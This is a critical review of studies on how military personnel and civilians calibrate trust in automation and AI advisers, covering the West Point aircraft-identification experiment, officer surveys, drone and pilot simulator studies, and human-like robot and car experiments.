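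The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the US Navy plans to fit Auto-GCAS to two of its carrier jets, the Super Hornet and the Growler.

The F-35 has had its own version since 2019, according to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The F-35 programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 collisions over the fleet's service life, but all 12 saves in Lockheed Martin's count involved F-16s. F-35 pilots who have watched Ocho's rescue may well trust their own system because of it. The two versions share a name and purpose, but they run on different aircraft, so a save by one is only indirect evidence about the other.

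## West Point cadets and target-identification advice

F-16 pilots heard about their ground-collision system in so many ways that it is hard to say how much its test record contributed to their trust. An experiment at West Point isolated the effect of a stated testing record. The experimenters told cadets how much testing an adviser had undergone and controlled whether its advice was right.

### How the experiment worked

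In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They had invited 529 cadets from a required international relations course and offered a very small amount of course credit for taking part.

Each cadet began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. Ten more rounds followed, each with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In the first five of these, the aircraft's features were partly hidden. In the last five, one feature could be completely invisible, so cadets could not always work out the answer.

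After a cadet's first answer, an adviser gave its own identification, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The experimenters presented the adviser as a teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or that it was still in testing. They also randomised whether its advice was right. These three variables made eight conditions. In a ninth, the cadets learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

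The comparison group came from a 2022 survey that used the same task in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The adviser was only loosely a teammate, since nobody had worked with it before or faced danger alongside it. The experiment is therefore a fairly clean test of the effect of a stated reputation.

### How often people changed their answers

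| Adviser | Cadets who changed their answer | Public who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| All advisers | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Cadets changed their answers just over half as often as the public did. They changed them nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, but whether the adviser was described as an AI or a human made almost no difference. Both descriptions had little effect on the public.

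These rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary tables, which give the share of changed answers as 14% for cadets and 23% for the public. The paper does not explain why the table figures are about twice as high. The higher figures are probably the ordinary rates, because the full nine-country survey also reports 23%, and the lower ones may count only some of the changes. Cadets changed their answers much less than the public on either set of figures, but the actual rates are uncertain.

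Both sets also understate how persuasive the advice was. There were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so the adviser agreed with the cadet in about half the rounds, and in those the cadet had no reason to change. If cadets changed their answers only when the adviser disagreed, changing in 14% of all rounds means changing in about 28% of the rounds with a disagreement.

### Wrong advice followed and right advice rejected

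A change of answer can be a mistake or a correction. To tell them apart, Kahn and colleagues looked at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where cadets could check the aircraft for themselves. They sorted the results into four outcomes. Following wrong advice counted as automation bias, and rejecting right advice counted as "algorithm aversion". Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice were correct responses.

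Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. Later in the paper, the figures are 8.3% and 18.2%. The two pairs differ mainly because they use different denominators. The lower figures are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The higher figures, which come from a statistical model, cover only the rounds with wrong advice, so they are the better measure.

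Even the higher pair probably understates the cadets' advantage. Wrong advice cannot mislead someone who has already chosen the same wrong answer, and the public had done so more often. During practice, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If those rates had carried over to the easier rounds, wrong advice would have overturned a right answer about 11% of the time among cadets and 35% among the public.

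The result for correct advice is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. They conclude that the two groups were equally reluctant to accept correct advice, and that this reluctance was far more common than following wrong advice.

The paper counts 229 rejections of right AI advice in the easier rounds, but that count almost certainly includes cadets who were right from the start, got advice that matched their answer and sensibly kept it. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice would have been right in about 258 of them. For all 229 to be real rejections, cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer in almost nine out of ten of those 258 rounds, at a task they had mostly got right in practice.

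The experiment therefore gives good evidence about how cadets responded to wrong advice but very little about how they responded to right advice, and both are needed to judge whether they could tell the two apart. The cadets' first answers could have shown how often those who started with a wrong answer changed it when the advice was right.

### Whether the cadets were better calibrated

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI advice was better calibrated than the public's. But the cadets were also much better at the task, which could explain why they needed less advice. Suppose a cadet who is right 77% of the time and a civilian who is right 52% of the time both expect the adviser to be right 70% of the time. When the adviser disagrees, the cadet should usually keep the first answer and the civilian should usually change it, even though they trust the adviser equally.

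After the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and AI background, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the civilians'. This is the best evidence that skill does not fully explain the difference. But five practice rounds with two possible answers are a crude test of skill. Chance alone would produce roughly three-quarters of the variation in the public's practice scores, so the adjustment probably accounted for only part of the difference in ability.

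The public scored only 52%, when guessing gives 50%, even with no time limit, a clear picture and feedback after every round. Many of them had probably not learned the task or were not trying. People who skim a survey would also miss the words about testing, which could be why the public did not respond to them. If so, the cadets were better calibrated than people who were barely paying attention.

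The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were 72% male and came from one country's army, while the public sample was 43% male and came from nine countries. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That seems right about the task, but three years of using chatbots could easily change how readily people accept an AI's advice.

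General trust in AI was almost the same in the two groups. On a seven-statement scale from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59. The paper reports this difference as highly significant, but its test counts each person ten times, once for every round. If each person is counted once, the difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups therefore relied on AI very differently despite trusting it about equally. However, the cadets on balance disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed.

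Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), goes beyond the evidence. The study had no group of untrained cadets, and the researchers say they cannot prove that training made the difference. Horowitz told the outlet only that training "could be effective", and added that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military. West Point also selects its students, so they may have been careful test-takers before they arrived.

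### Knowledge of AI

If training did help, it might work by teaching cadets about AI. The case for this comes from the original survey. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that survey of about 9,000 adults. The researchers scored each person's AI background, a mixture of knowledge, familiarity and experience, and measured how often people changed their answers after AI advice. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

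The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than the paper's title suggests, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The upper end is also based on few people, as only 25 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly. Under the published coefficients, the switching rate falls to 16% only at a background score of 1. The highest score in the sample was 0.86, where the predicted rate is about 19%, nearly the same as at the lowest scores.

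Kahn and colleagues explain the cadets' results by saying that they start further along the curve towards accurate calibration. But the curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, and the cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the index. They should therefore have been among the people most willing to change their answers, but they were less willing than the public. AI background also did not predict who followed wrong advice in the West Point analysis. Knowledge of AI, at least as these questions measure it, was probably not what protected the cadets.

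The nine-country survey offers one sign that knowledge of AI helps people tell good advice from bad. Among people who had done badly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn examined the cases in which AI advice led them to switch from a wrong answer to a right one or from right to wrong. The share of these switches that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Such selectivity is closer to what an army would want from its operators than a low rate of changing answers.

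The survey also suggests that the cadets may have paid attention to testing because they were good at the task. People who got every practice round right changed their answers about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI and 16% for one still in testing. People with poor practice scores changed theirs about equally often for both. Civilians who were good at the task behaved rather like the cadets, even though they had no military training.

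### A testing record as a reputation

The experimenters randomised whether the advice was right separately from how the adviser was described, so an adviser described as "extensively tested" was right about half the time, as was one described as still in testing. Cadets who trusted the "extensively tested" adviser more were relying on a description unrelated to its performance. They could hardly have discovered this, because each cadet saw each description only four or five times.

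Both groups relied on the adviser more than its actual reliability justified. Someone who is right 77% of the time loses accuracy, on average, by deferring to an adviser that is no more accurate than chance. The cadets made this mistake less often than the public. It barely reduced accuracy for people who were already guessing.

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a good habit. West Point tries to teach "justified confidence", meaning that a cadet's expectations of a system should match its real accuracy, and outside the laboratory a tested system is usually more accurate than an unfinished one. Their defence is reasonable, because asking about a system's tests is a better rule than preferring humans to machines or the reverse, and a habit can be sound even if an experiment is set up to make it fail.

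But the cadets heard only that the adviser had been tested, not how well it did, and an adviser can do badly in extensive tests. To warrant trust in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, the statement would have had to include something like the adviser's error rate on partly hidden aircraft.

Without such a number, we can't tell how strongly the cadets should have responded. If well-tested systems were typically right 90% of the time and unfinished ones 70%, an unsure cadet with 77% accuracy should side with the tested adviser in every disagreement and with the unfinished one in none. Disagreements came up in about half the rounds, so cadets would change their answers in about 50% of rounds with the tested adviser and 0% with the unfinished one, or the rates would be somewhat closer together because cadets could sometimes see the answer for themselves. The actual rates were 8.5% and 4.6%, so on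 these assumptions the cadets responded in the right direction but far too weakly, which Lee and See would call poor resolution.

### Officers and cadets rate imaginary weapons

Surveys by Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College gave respondents more detail about performance. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read about and rated nine versions of an imaginary AI technology. The survey randomly varied nine features, including precision, degree of autonomy and the number of civilians killed. This method, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature affects the ratings.

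On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust was 0.59 for moderate precision, 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. Their trust rose with the reliability they read about. This is the least demanding sense in which trust can track reliability, because the officers did not use a machine or decide whether to accept its output.

The ratings also reflected more than expected performance. Trust fell to 0.47 when the technology killed the most civilians, 0.31 lower than when it killed the fewest. That drop was nearly three times the effect of moving from the lowest precision to the highest. A weapon could kill many civilians while working as its designers intended, so an officer might give it a low rating because he objected to its use, even if he believed it worked. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because it will perform reliably, but some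 officers seem to have rated whether anyone should use it at all.

In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. He reported for the Modern War Institute that these cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate AI, especially when it contributed most to the mission. This is consistent with the West Point result, which compared cadets with civilians of the same age rather than with senior officers.

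The cadets may tolerate errors without over-trusting the system. Someone who knows that a system misidentifies one target in ten and still wants to use it already has an accurate belief about its reliability, so more training on reliability would not change that person's mind. An army that thinks the error rate is too high would have to forbid the system or argue about the harm its errors cause.

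Support can exceed trust among senior officers as well. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss why the generations differ. Lushenko says that senior officers have learned to support capabilities they do not trust, because military leaders keep describing AI as decisive. Such an officer might order a unit to use a system while privately expecting it to fail.

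Lushenko and Sparrow note in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024) that researchers often assume junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. Sparrow, a philosopher, warns in the podcast that growing up with computers is no reason to defer to young people's attitudes, since people can be used to a technology without understanding it. Henschke, also a philosopher, adds that the machines may deserve more or less trust than people give them. Surveys about imaginary machines cannot show whether people trust the real ones too much or too little.

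### When the advice concerns a strike

Israeli military personnel did distinguish between AI and human advisers. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, describes two experiments with a replica of an AI system used in targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 participants showed strong "algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. They were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI, according to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

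Preferring human advice is a mistake only if the AI is at least as reliable. The aircraft task had correct answers, so Kahn and colleagues could count how often people followed wrong advice. Whether to approve a strike also depends on how many civilian deaths a target can justify, and comparing approval rates for human and AI advice does not show which approvals were errors. Participants could have approved fewer strikes on the AI's advice than on a human's and still have approved too many in both cases.

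The stakes may explain why the source of the advice mattered to the Israeli participants but not to the West Point cadets, whose aircraft quiz put no lives at risk. The information participants received may also matter. Every adviser at West Point came with a statement about its testing, worded the same for humans and machines. In Israel, the gap between human and AI advice disappeared once participants received more detailed information. The gap resembles swift trust, because participants who received little detail had little to go on beyond the category "AI" or "intelligence officer".

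## Military aviators in simulators

The West Point cadets heard how much testing an adviser had undergone but hardly saw it perform. In simulator experiments, pilots or drone operators watch the machine work while they carry out a mission, and the researchers decide how often it fails. These studies can therefore show whether professionals adjust their trust and behaviour to what they see.

### Whether distrust spreads from one drone to the others

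A pilot who controls several drones may lose trust in all of them when one goes wrong. Researchers call this the pull-down effect. They had studied it only in the laboratory until Joseph Lyons and colleagues looked for it among fighter pilots in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* (2024). Dolan (2024) describes the experiment in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*.

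Thirteen experienced pilots, some retired, each flew six scenarios with four drones in a cockpit simulator. They had to watch the drones for errors, report odd behaviour and choose one drone to strike a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one of the drones was unreliable. Each pilot therefore saw four unreliable drones, 12 reliable ones that flew beside an unreliable one, and eight in scenarios where all four were reliable.

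A faulty drone increased the pilots' workload, but it did not significantly lower their trust in the reliable drones around it. Dolan attributes this to the pilots' expertise, which is possible, but the experiment had no novices for comparison. Lyons was more careful, saying that the team had found no evidence that distrust spread from the faulty drone to the others and that other researchers needed to repeat the study.

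Dolan gives no effect sizes, and the study had only 13 pilots. Comparing each pilot's trust with and without a faulty drone nearby would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if it averaged about 0.85 standard deviations. A drop of half a standard deviation would be missed about six times in ten. Even if the measured average drop were exactly zero, the margin of error would be about 0.6 standard deviations either way. For example, if the pilots' individual changes had a standard deviation of one point on a seven-point scale, the true drop could still be more than half a point. The experiment makes it unlikely that distrust spread strongly, but it may have spread moderately.

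Lyons's team also gave some drones different names and hinted that they had different capabilities, to see whether this would help pilots judge them separately. It made no measurable difference. Lyons thought the scenarios might have given pilots too little reason to care which type of drone they used.

In the simulator, the other drones were reliable, so pilots who kept trusting them were right. Doing the same with real drones that run the same software might be a mistake. Suppose one software release in ten has a serious defect, and that drones err on 50% of missions with the defect and 5% without it. Before the first flight, a pilot should expect any drone to err on 9.5% of missions. Once one drone has erred, the chance that the release is defective rises to about 53%, and the pilot should expect the others to err on about 29% of their missions. The pilot would then have reason to trust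 the other drones somewhat less, unless the pilot knew that the error came from something like a damaged sensor on one aircraft.

### Aviators and automation that was right 70% or 90% of the time

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a study from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, tested more directly whether aviators respond to a machine's reliability. Seventeen Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours, did four jobs at once on a computer: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any job to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance on that job dropped too far.

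Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes. The automation was 70% reliable in two of them and 90% reliable in the other two, in random order. Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each one they rated their trust in this automation.

The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability (all p > .10). Ranes and colleagues also collected trust ratings, but do not report whether these differed between the two levels.

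Using both versions equally was not necessarily a mistake. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have considered both "good enough" for someone with three other jobs to do. It makes sense for an aviator who would get a job right only 60% of the time by hand to use either version, but one who would get it right 80% of the time should use only the more reliable version. Aviators who used the automation more scored better, by about one point for every extra 10% of the time. But that is an average over both versions, and the less reliable one may have helped much less or even done harm.

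The aviators may also not have noticed the difference. The researchers made the automation less reliable by changing how quickly and how closely it did its job, which is harder to spot than an outright error. Even with outright errors, the aviators would have needed a while to notice. A machine that is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of making no more than two errors in ten attempts, which would also be normal for a machine that is right 90% of the time.

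Whether the aviators switched on the automation without a prompt depended mostly on the task. Across all the trials, they did so 59 times out of 68 for managing resources and 51 times for tracking, but only 25 times for communications and 24 for monitoring systems. Ranes and colleagues point out that managing resources and tracking are natural tasks to hand over because they need constant attention. However, aviators were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high, whichever task it concerned.

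Aviators with a stronger general disposition to trust automation also reported more trust after the trials (p = .047). This is unsurprising, since both questionnaires measure self-reported trust in automated systems. But neither questionnaire predicted how long the aviators kept the automation on (all p > .48), and neither significantly predicted whether they switched it on unprompted or followed prompts.

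### Drone operators and a target-finding aid

The laboratory's 2022 experiment compared trust ratings at two levels of reliability. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues put 22 Army drone operators in the simulator the Army uses for its Gray Eagle and Shadow drones. During a one-hour mission, the operators searched a busy civilian area for an important target. They also tested a new aid that alerted them when it detected an enemy armoured vehicle, and they had to check whether the vehicle was there. The aid was 90% accurate for 11 operators and 70% accurate, with more false alarms, for the other 11.

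Two standard trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between the groups (p = .77 and .82). Based on earlier studies, the researchers had expected a difference of about one standard deviation, but they found less than 0.2. They had planned to test 34 people, but the pandemic interfered with recruitment. With 11 people in each group, they had only about a 60% chance of detecting the difference they expected. The margin of error is about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the experiment hardly rules out that difference.

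The groups did differ on two individual questions. Operators with the more accurate aid were more likely to say that it analysed problems consistently, and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. These answers are only weak evidence that some operators noticed the aid's accuracy, because comparing groups on 20 questions should produce about one difference this large by chance.

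Wilson and colleagues also report that accuracy affected trust most among tired operators. Most had come to the simulator after a working day of more than 12 hours. Among the most tired, trust was about 5 points higher for the accurate aid than for the inaccurate one, compared with 0.4 points among the least tired. But sorting 22 people by accuracy and three levels of tiredness leaves fewer than four in each group on average, so one or two unusual operators could produce this pattern. The researchers also measured tiredness after the mission, so an hour of false alarms may have added to it.

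The researchers recorded how often operators clicked on the aid's suggested targets but did not report the results. The click rate might have been a poor measure of trust anyway, because operators were told in the mission briefing to check every alert.

### Whether small samples and low stakes hide a real link

Ranes and colleagues conclude that what aviators said about trust was unrelated to how they used the automation, but 17 people are too few to establish that. If the true correlation between aviators' general disposition to trust and their use of automation were .3, a study of this size would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. A study would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance.

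Low stakes could also weaken the link between trust and behaviour, because an aviator who distrusts the automation in a simulator can try it anyway and lose only points. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) raised the stakes for 40 civilians in a driving simulator with an automated car. The risky drive had heavy rain, poor visibility and a threat to withhold half of the participants' pay if they drove badly. Participants reported less trust on this drive than on an easy one, took over the controls more often and watched the road more. Their behaviour was therefore consistent with their reported trust, which fits the counter-argument. But the car also swerved slightly towards the lane marking on the risky drive, so the drivers may have been reacting to worse automation as well as to higher stakes.

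Another possibility is that researchers ask about trust at the wrong time. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) argues that a questionnaire after a task is unlikely to correlate well with behaviour during it, partly because trust may have changed in between. Participants in the study could update a trust rating while directing drones in a simulated rescue after a tornado. Behaviour suggesting high trust was more common when they reported high trust. Only five of the 28 participants had operated drones before.

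*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) then used the same rating in an F-16 simulator. It provides the best evidence that pilots' trust can follow reliability. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience each flew up to four missions with four drones against enemy air defences. A computer combined the drones' sensor readings and advised whether each of five possible targets was real or a decoy. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

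Trust averaged 3.82 out of 5 on missions with mostly good advice and 2.37 on missions with mostly bad advice. Participants also followed good advice much more often than bad. Scielzo and Lin seem to have analysed each person's missions as if different people had flown them, which makes the results look more certain than they are, but a gap this large is still unlikely to be due to chance. Scielzo and Lin's employer paid for the study and had helped develop the trust rating.

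The advice in this experiment varied far more in quality than the Army laboratory's 70% and 90% automation, and participants found out about every mistake, which probably explains much of the contrast with the Army results. Yet trust depended mainly on how good the advice was at the start of a mission. Trust did not change significantly when the advice's accuracy changed partway through, so participants could trust a machine too much if it began well and then failed.

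The timing of the trust measurements does not explain the gap between trust and use in these results. Participants' trust ratings during the mission did not correlate significantly with how often they followed advice, while their scores on a questionnaire afterwards did (r = .48). Hartzler and colleagues' argument implies the opposite pattern.

Good advice could raise both trust and how often people followed the advice, so even the correlation of .48 does not show that trust made them follow it. Participants could check the individual drones' readings before deciding, so someone who ignored their general feelings about the system and checked every target would still follow good advice more often than bad. To find out whether trust itself matters, researchers would have to compare people who received equally good advice.

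In a larger civilian study, people changed how much they used an automated aid, but their stated trust in it did not change. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked 80 people online to judge whether images were mostly blue or mostly orange. People answered, saw the aid's answer and could then change theirs. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

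Trust ratings, which people gave every ten trials, stayed about the same in both groups and did not reflect a small change in behavior. When the aid disagreed with them, people switched to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. The estimated switching rate rose by about 10 percentage points in one group and fell by about 15 in the other, while the aid's reliability changed by 50. Only the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

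### What follows if trust and use come apart

Armies often try to change how much operators use a machine by changing how much they trust it, but this may not work if something else drives their behaviour. Wilson and colleagues mention Army operators who land the Shadow drone by hand, although its automatic landing is highly reliable and the manual procedure is long and error-prone. Showing these operators the system's landing record would help if they doubt the automation, but would do little if they trust it and want to keep their skills up.

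Use can also rise while trust falls. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how a harder task can make people rely more on an automated aid, even as the aid's extra errors lower their trust in it. Suppose an aviator rates their trust in an automated tracker at 3 out of 7 but leaves it on 80% of the time because three other jobs need attention. If the tracker does worse than the aviator would by hand, even allowing for those other jobs, the aviator is over-relying on it despite the low trust rating.

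Surveys alone cannot show over-reliance. F-16 pilots reported very high trust in their third year with the ground-collision system, but their answers do not show how often they overrode it or switched it off. Records of use are not enough to establish trust either, because an overloaded operator may accept help from a machine that they rightly distrust.

If workload drives use, commanders could change operators' behaviour by giving them fewer jobs at once or changing when the machine offers help. The Army laboratory's prompts appeared when an aviator was already doing badly, and aviators followed them more readily when they were busy. That is useful if the automation is good, but the prompts arrive when operators have the least time to check them.

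## Human-like robots and software agents in the laboratory

The drones and decision aids in the military simulators did not look or sound much like people, so those experiments can't show whether a machine gains trust by resembling a human teammate. Psychologists have studied this more directly since the 1990s by giving computers, cars and robots anthropomorphic features, such as a team role, a name, a voice or a face. Most participants in these studies were students or people who do small paid tasks online, and few had anything serious to lose.

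Giving a machine a name does not make it more reliable, so any trust the name adds is unrelated to reliability, although it may still help someone who trusted the machine too little. To test whether human-like features also make people accept wrong output, an experiment must use a machine that is sometimes wrong and record what people do when it is.

### A shared evaluation

Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, asked 56 undergraduates to rank 12 items, such as a flashlight and a quart of water, by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student then discussed every item with a computer and ranked the list again. The researchers told half the students that they were on the "blue team" with a teammate called the "blue computer", and the others that they were individuals working with a "green computer". They also told half the students that they and the computer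 would receive the same evaluation, and the rest that only their own work would count.

The team name made no significant difference. Students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team, thought the computer's information was better and moved their rankings closer to the computer's. The test statistic for that last effect, F(1, 52) = 10.80, implies a large difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. The name could still have had a modest effect, because with 56 students the margin of error is about half a standard deviation either way, though Nass and colleagues doubt that the sample was too small to reveal one.

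A shared evaluation is a mild form of shared risk, because both partners do well or badly together. It gave the students no reason to think the computer's advice was better, but they may have moved towards that advice because they expected evaluators to mark down a pair that disagreed. Students who expected to be judged alone may also have resisted the computer to show that they could think for themselves. In that case, part of the difference between the groups came from lower reliance among students judged alone, rather than higher reliance among those judged with the computer.

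The researchers did not vary the computer's reliability. They generated its rankings from the student's own, so an item the student had ranked second always came fifth on the computer's list. They did not score whether moving towards that list made a student's answer better or worse. The experiment is good evidence that people will rely more on a machine for a social reason, but it doesn't show that they accept more wrong answers.

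### A car called Iris

Bomb-disposal technicians named their robots and still complained about them, which suggests that a name alone has little effect. *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) tested a name together with a voice on 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some a car that could control its own steering and speed, and some the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. The voice explained the car's features from much the same script that an experimenter used with the nameless car. On the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car in a crash designed to be almost impossible to avoid.

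People in Iris stayed calmer during the crash than people in the nameless self-driving car, by about 0.7 standard deviations on a measure that combined heart rate with observers' ratings of how startled they looked. Before the crash, participants had answered eight questions about trust, such as how willing they were to give up control to the car, and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly (p = .14). The paper concludes that people trusted Iris more, based on an average of these answers and the reactions to the crash. Later work sometimes overstates the result. For example, *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) states that the name and voice raised self-reported trust.

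Calmness is a doubtful measure of trust and does not measure reliance. A pleasant voice may soothe people without changing what they expect of the car or how soon they would take the wheel. One group also received its instructions from the car and the other from an experimenter, which could have affected how relaxed they were.

Both self-driving cars drove equally well and had the same crash, so the experiment did not vary reliability or give anyone wrong advice to accept or reject. People blamed Iris and her makers less than they blamed the nameless car and its makers (p = .03), which was reasonable because the other driver had caused the crash. Waytz and colleagues did not test whether people would also excuse a named machine for its own mistakes. Operators who did so would learn less from those mistakes. Rank may influence blame too. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed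 less in human-autonomy teaming* (2024) states its finding in its title, and the finding matters to any army that presents a machine as a junior member of the squad.

### An adviser that gets worse

*Almost Human* (De Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually got worse. Trust held up better when the adviser was more human-like, a resistance the researchers call trust resilience. This effect was greater under more uncertainty and largely disappeared when the advisers tried to repair trust as a person might.

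One possible reason is that people expect mistakes from humans but near perfection from a computer, so the computer's first mistakes shock them. People may also assume that a person's performance will recover. Because the advice in these experiments only got worse, people who were slow to lose trust would tend to overrate the adviser and, if they acted on that trust, to accept more wrong advice. But if trust in the plain computer had already fallen below what its reliability justified, trust that declined more slowly was closer to the adviser's actual reliability.

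Whether slow adjustment does harm in practice depends on how long the adviser stays less reliable. Suppose an operator is right 75% of the time alone and follows an adviser while they think it does better than that. The adviser has always been right, but its reliability drops to 60%. The operator revises their estimate of its reliability after every 20 pieces of advice. A fast operator closes half the gap between the old estimate and the adviser's current reliability each time, so the estimate falls from 100% to 80% and then to 70%, and they stop following the adviser after 40 pieces of advice. A slow operator closes a fifth of the gap each time and stops after 100.

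| | Fast operator | Slow operator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed if the drop is permanent | 16 | 40 |
| Estimate of reliability if the adviser recovers after 40 pieces of advice | 70% | 86% |
| Correct decisions in the 100 cases after that recovery | 75 | 100 |

If the drop is permanent, the slow operator follows 24 more wrong answers than the fast one. If the adviser recovers after 40 pieces of advice, both operators have followed the same 16 wrong answers, but the fast operator has just stopped following an adviser that is always right again. In the table, this operator then stops looking at the advice and never sees the recovery. An operator who kept checking the advice would start following it again after 20 cases and lose only five correct decisions.

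The operator cannot tell from the adviser's face whether the drop in reliability is temporary or permanent. So even when slow adjustment turns out to help, the extra trust is not warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because it would have lasted just as long if the adviser had never recovered.

It is also uncertain how general the slower loss of trust is. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* reports a replication in which 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. They guessed alone, saw a recommendation, rated their trust and then gave a final answer. The recommendations came from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and each adviser's reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, then 0%. Trust declined somewhat differently across the advisers, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

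This doesn't refute the original result. If the words were spread evenly, each person saw only six per adviser at each level of reliability, which is few for judging four advisers separately. Seeing all four side by side may also have made it obvious that they were getting worse together. But the effect disappeared in a vocabulary task, so armies shouldn't count on it, or fear it, in every human-like machine.

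### Following a robot that has already failed

Most people following a guide robot out of a burning building will never have seen it before, so they must decide quickly whether to trust it. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, studied this decision in a virtual office building that people explored on their own computers. Participants chose whether to use a guide robot, looked for the exit, and made the same choice again in a new building. The robot went straight to the exit, took a roundabout route, or led them to a corner with no exit and stopped.

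In the first experiment, 106 people could earn a bonus of up to a dollar per round for getting out fast. In the second, the researchers told 129 people to act as if they were in a real emergency and would survive only if they found the exit in time. The table covers people who had used the robot in the first round.

| | Used the robot again after good guidance | Used it again after a failure | Said they trusted it after good guidance | Said they trusted it after a failure |
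|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus | 83% | 70% | 80% | 40% |
| Simulated emergency | 97% | About 50% | 90% | About 35% |

With a bonus at stake, many people used a robot they said they did not trust, some out of curiosity and others because they thought a poor guide was better than none. In the simulated emergency, trust and use fell together. Robinette and colleagues conclude that small cash rewards are a poor substitute for danger in research on trust. But the timing of the questions may explain part of the gap between trust and use. Participants rated their trust after the second round, in which the robot performed as it had in the first, so those who used a bad robot twice had already seen it fail twice.

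Leaving the robot after one failure was the better bet. If people initially consider every success rate equally likely, one failure should lower their estimate of the robot's chance of succeeding next time to one in three. The researchers had told participants that about half of people survived without a robot, so the half of participants who stayed with the robot relied on it too much.

People behaved quite differently in a real building, as Robinette, Li and colleagues report in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each of 26 people to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. For half of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, the robot was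 pointing with lit-up arms to an exit at the back of the building, and all 26 followed it instead of heading for the marked door they had come in by.

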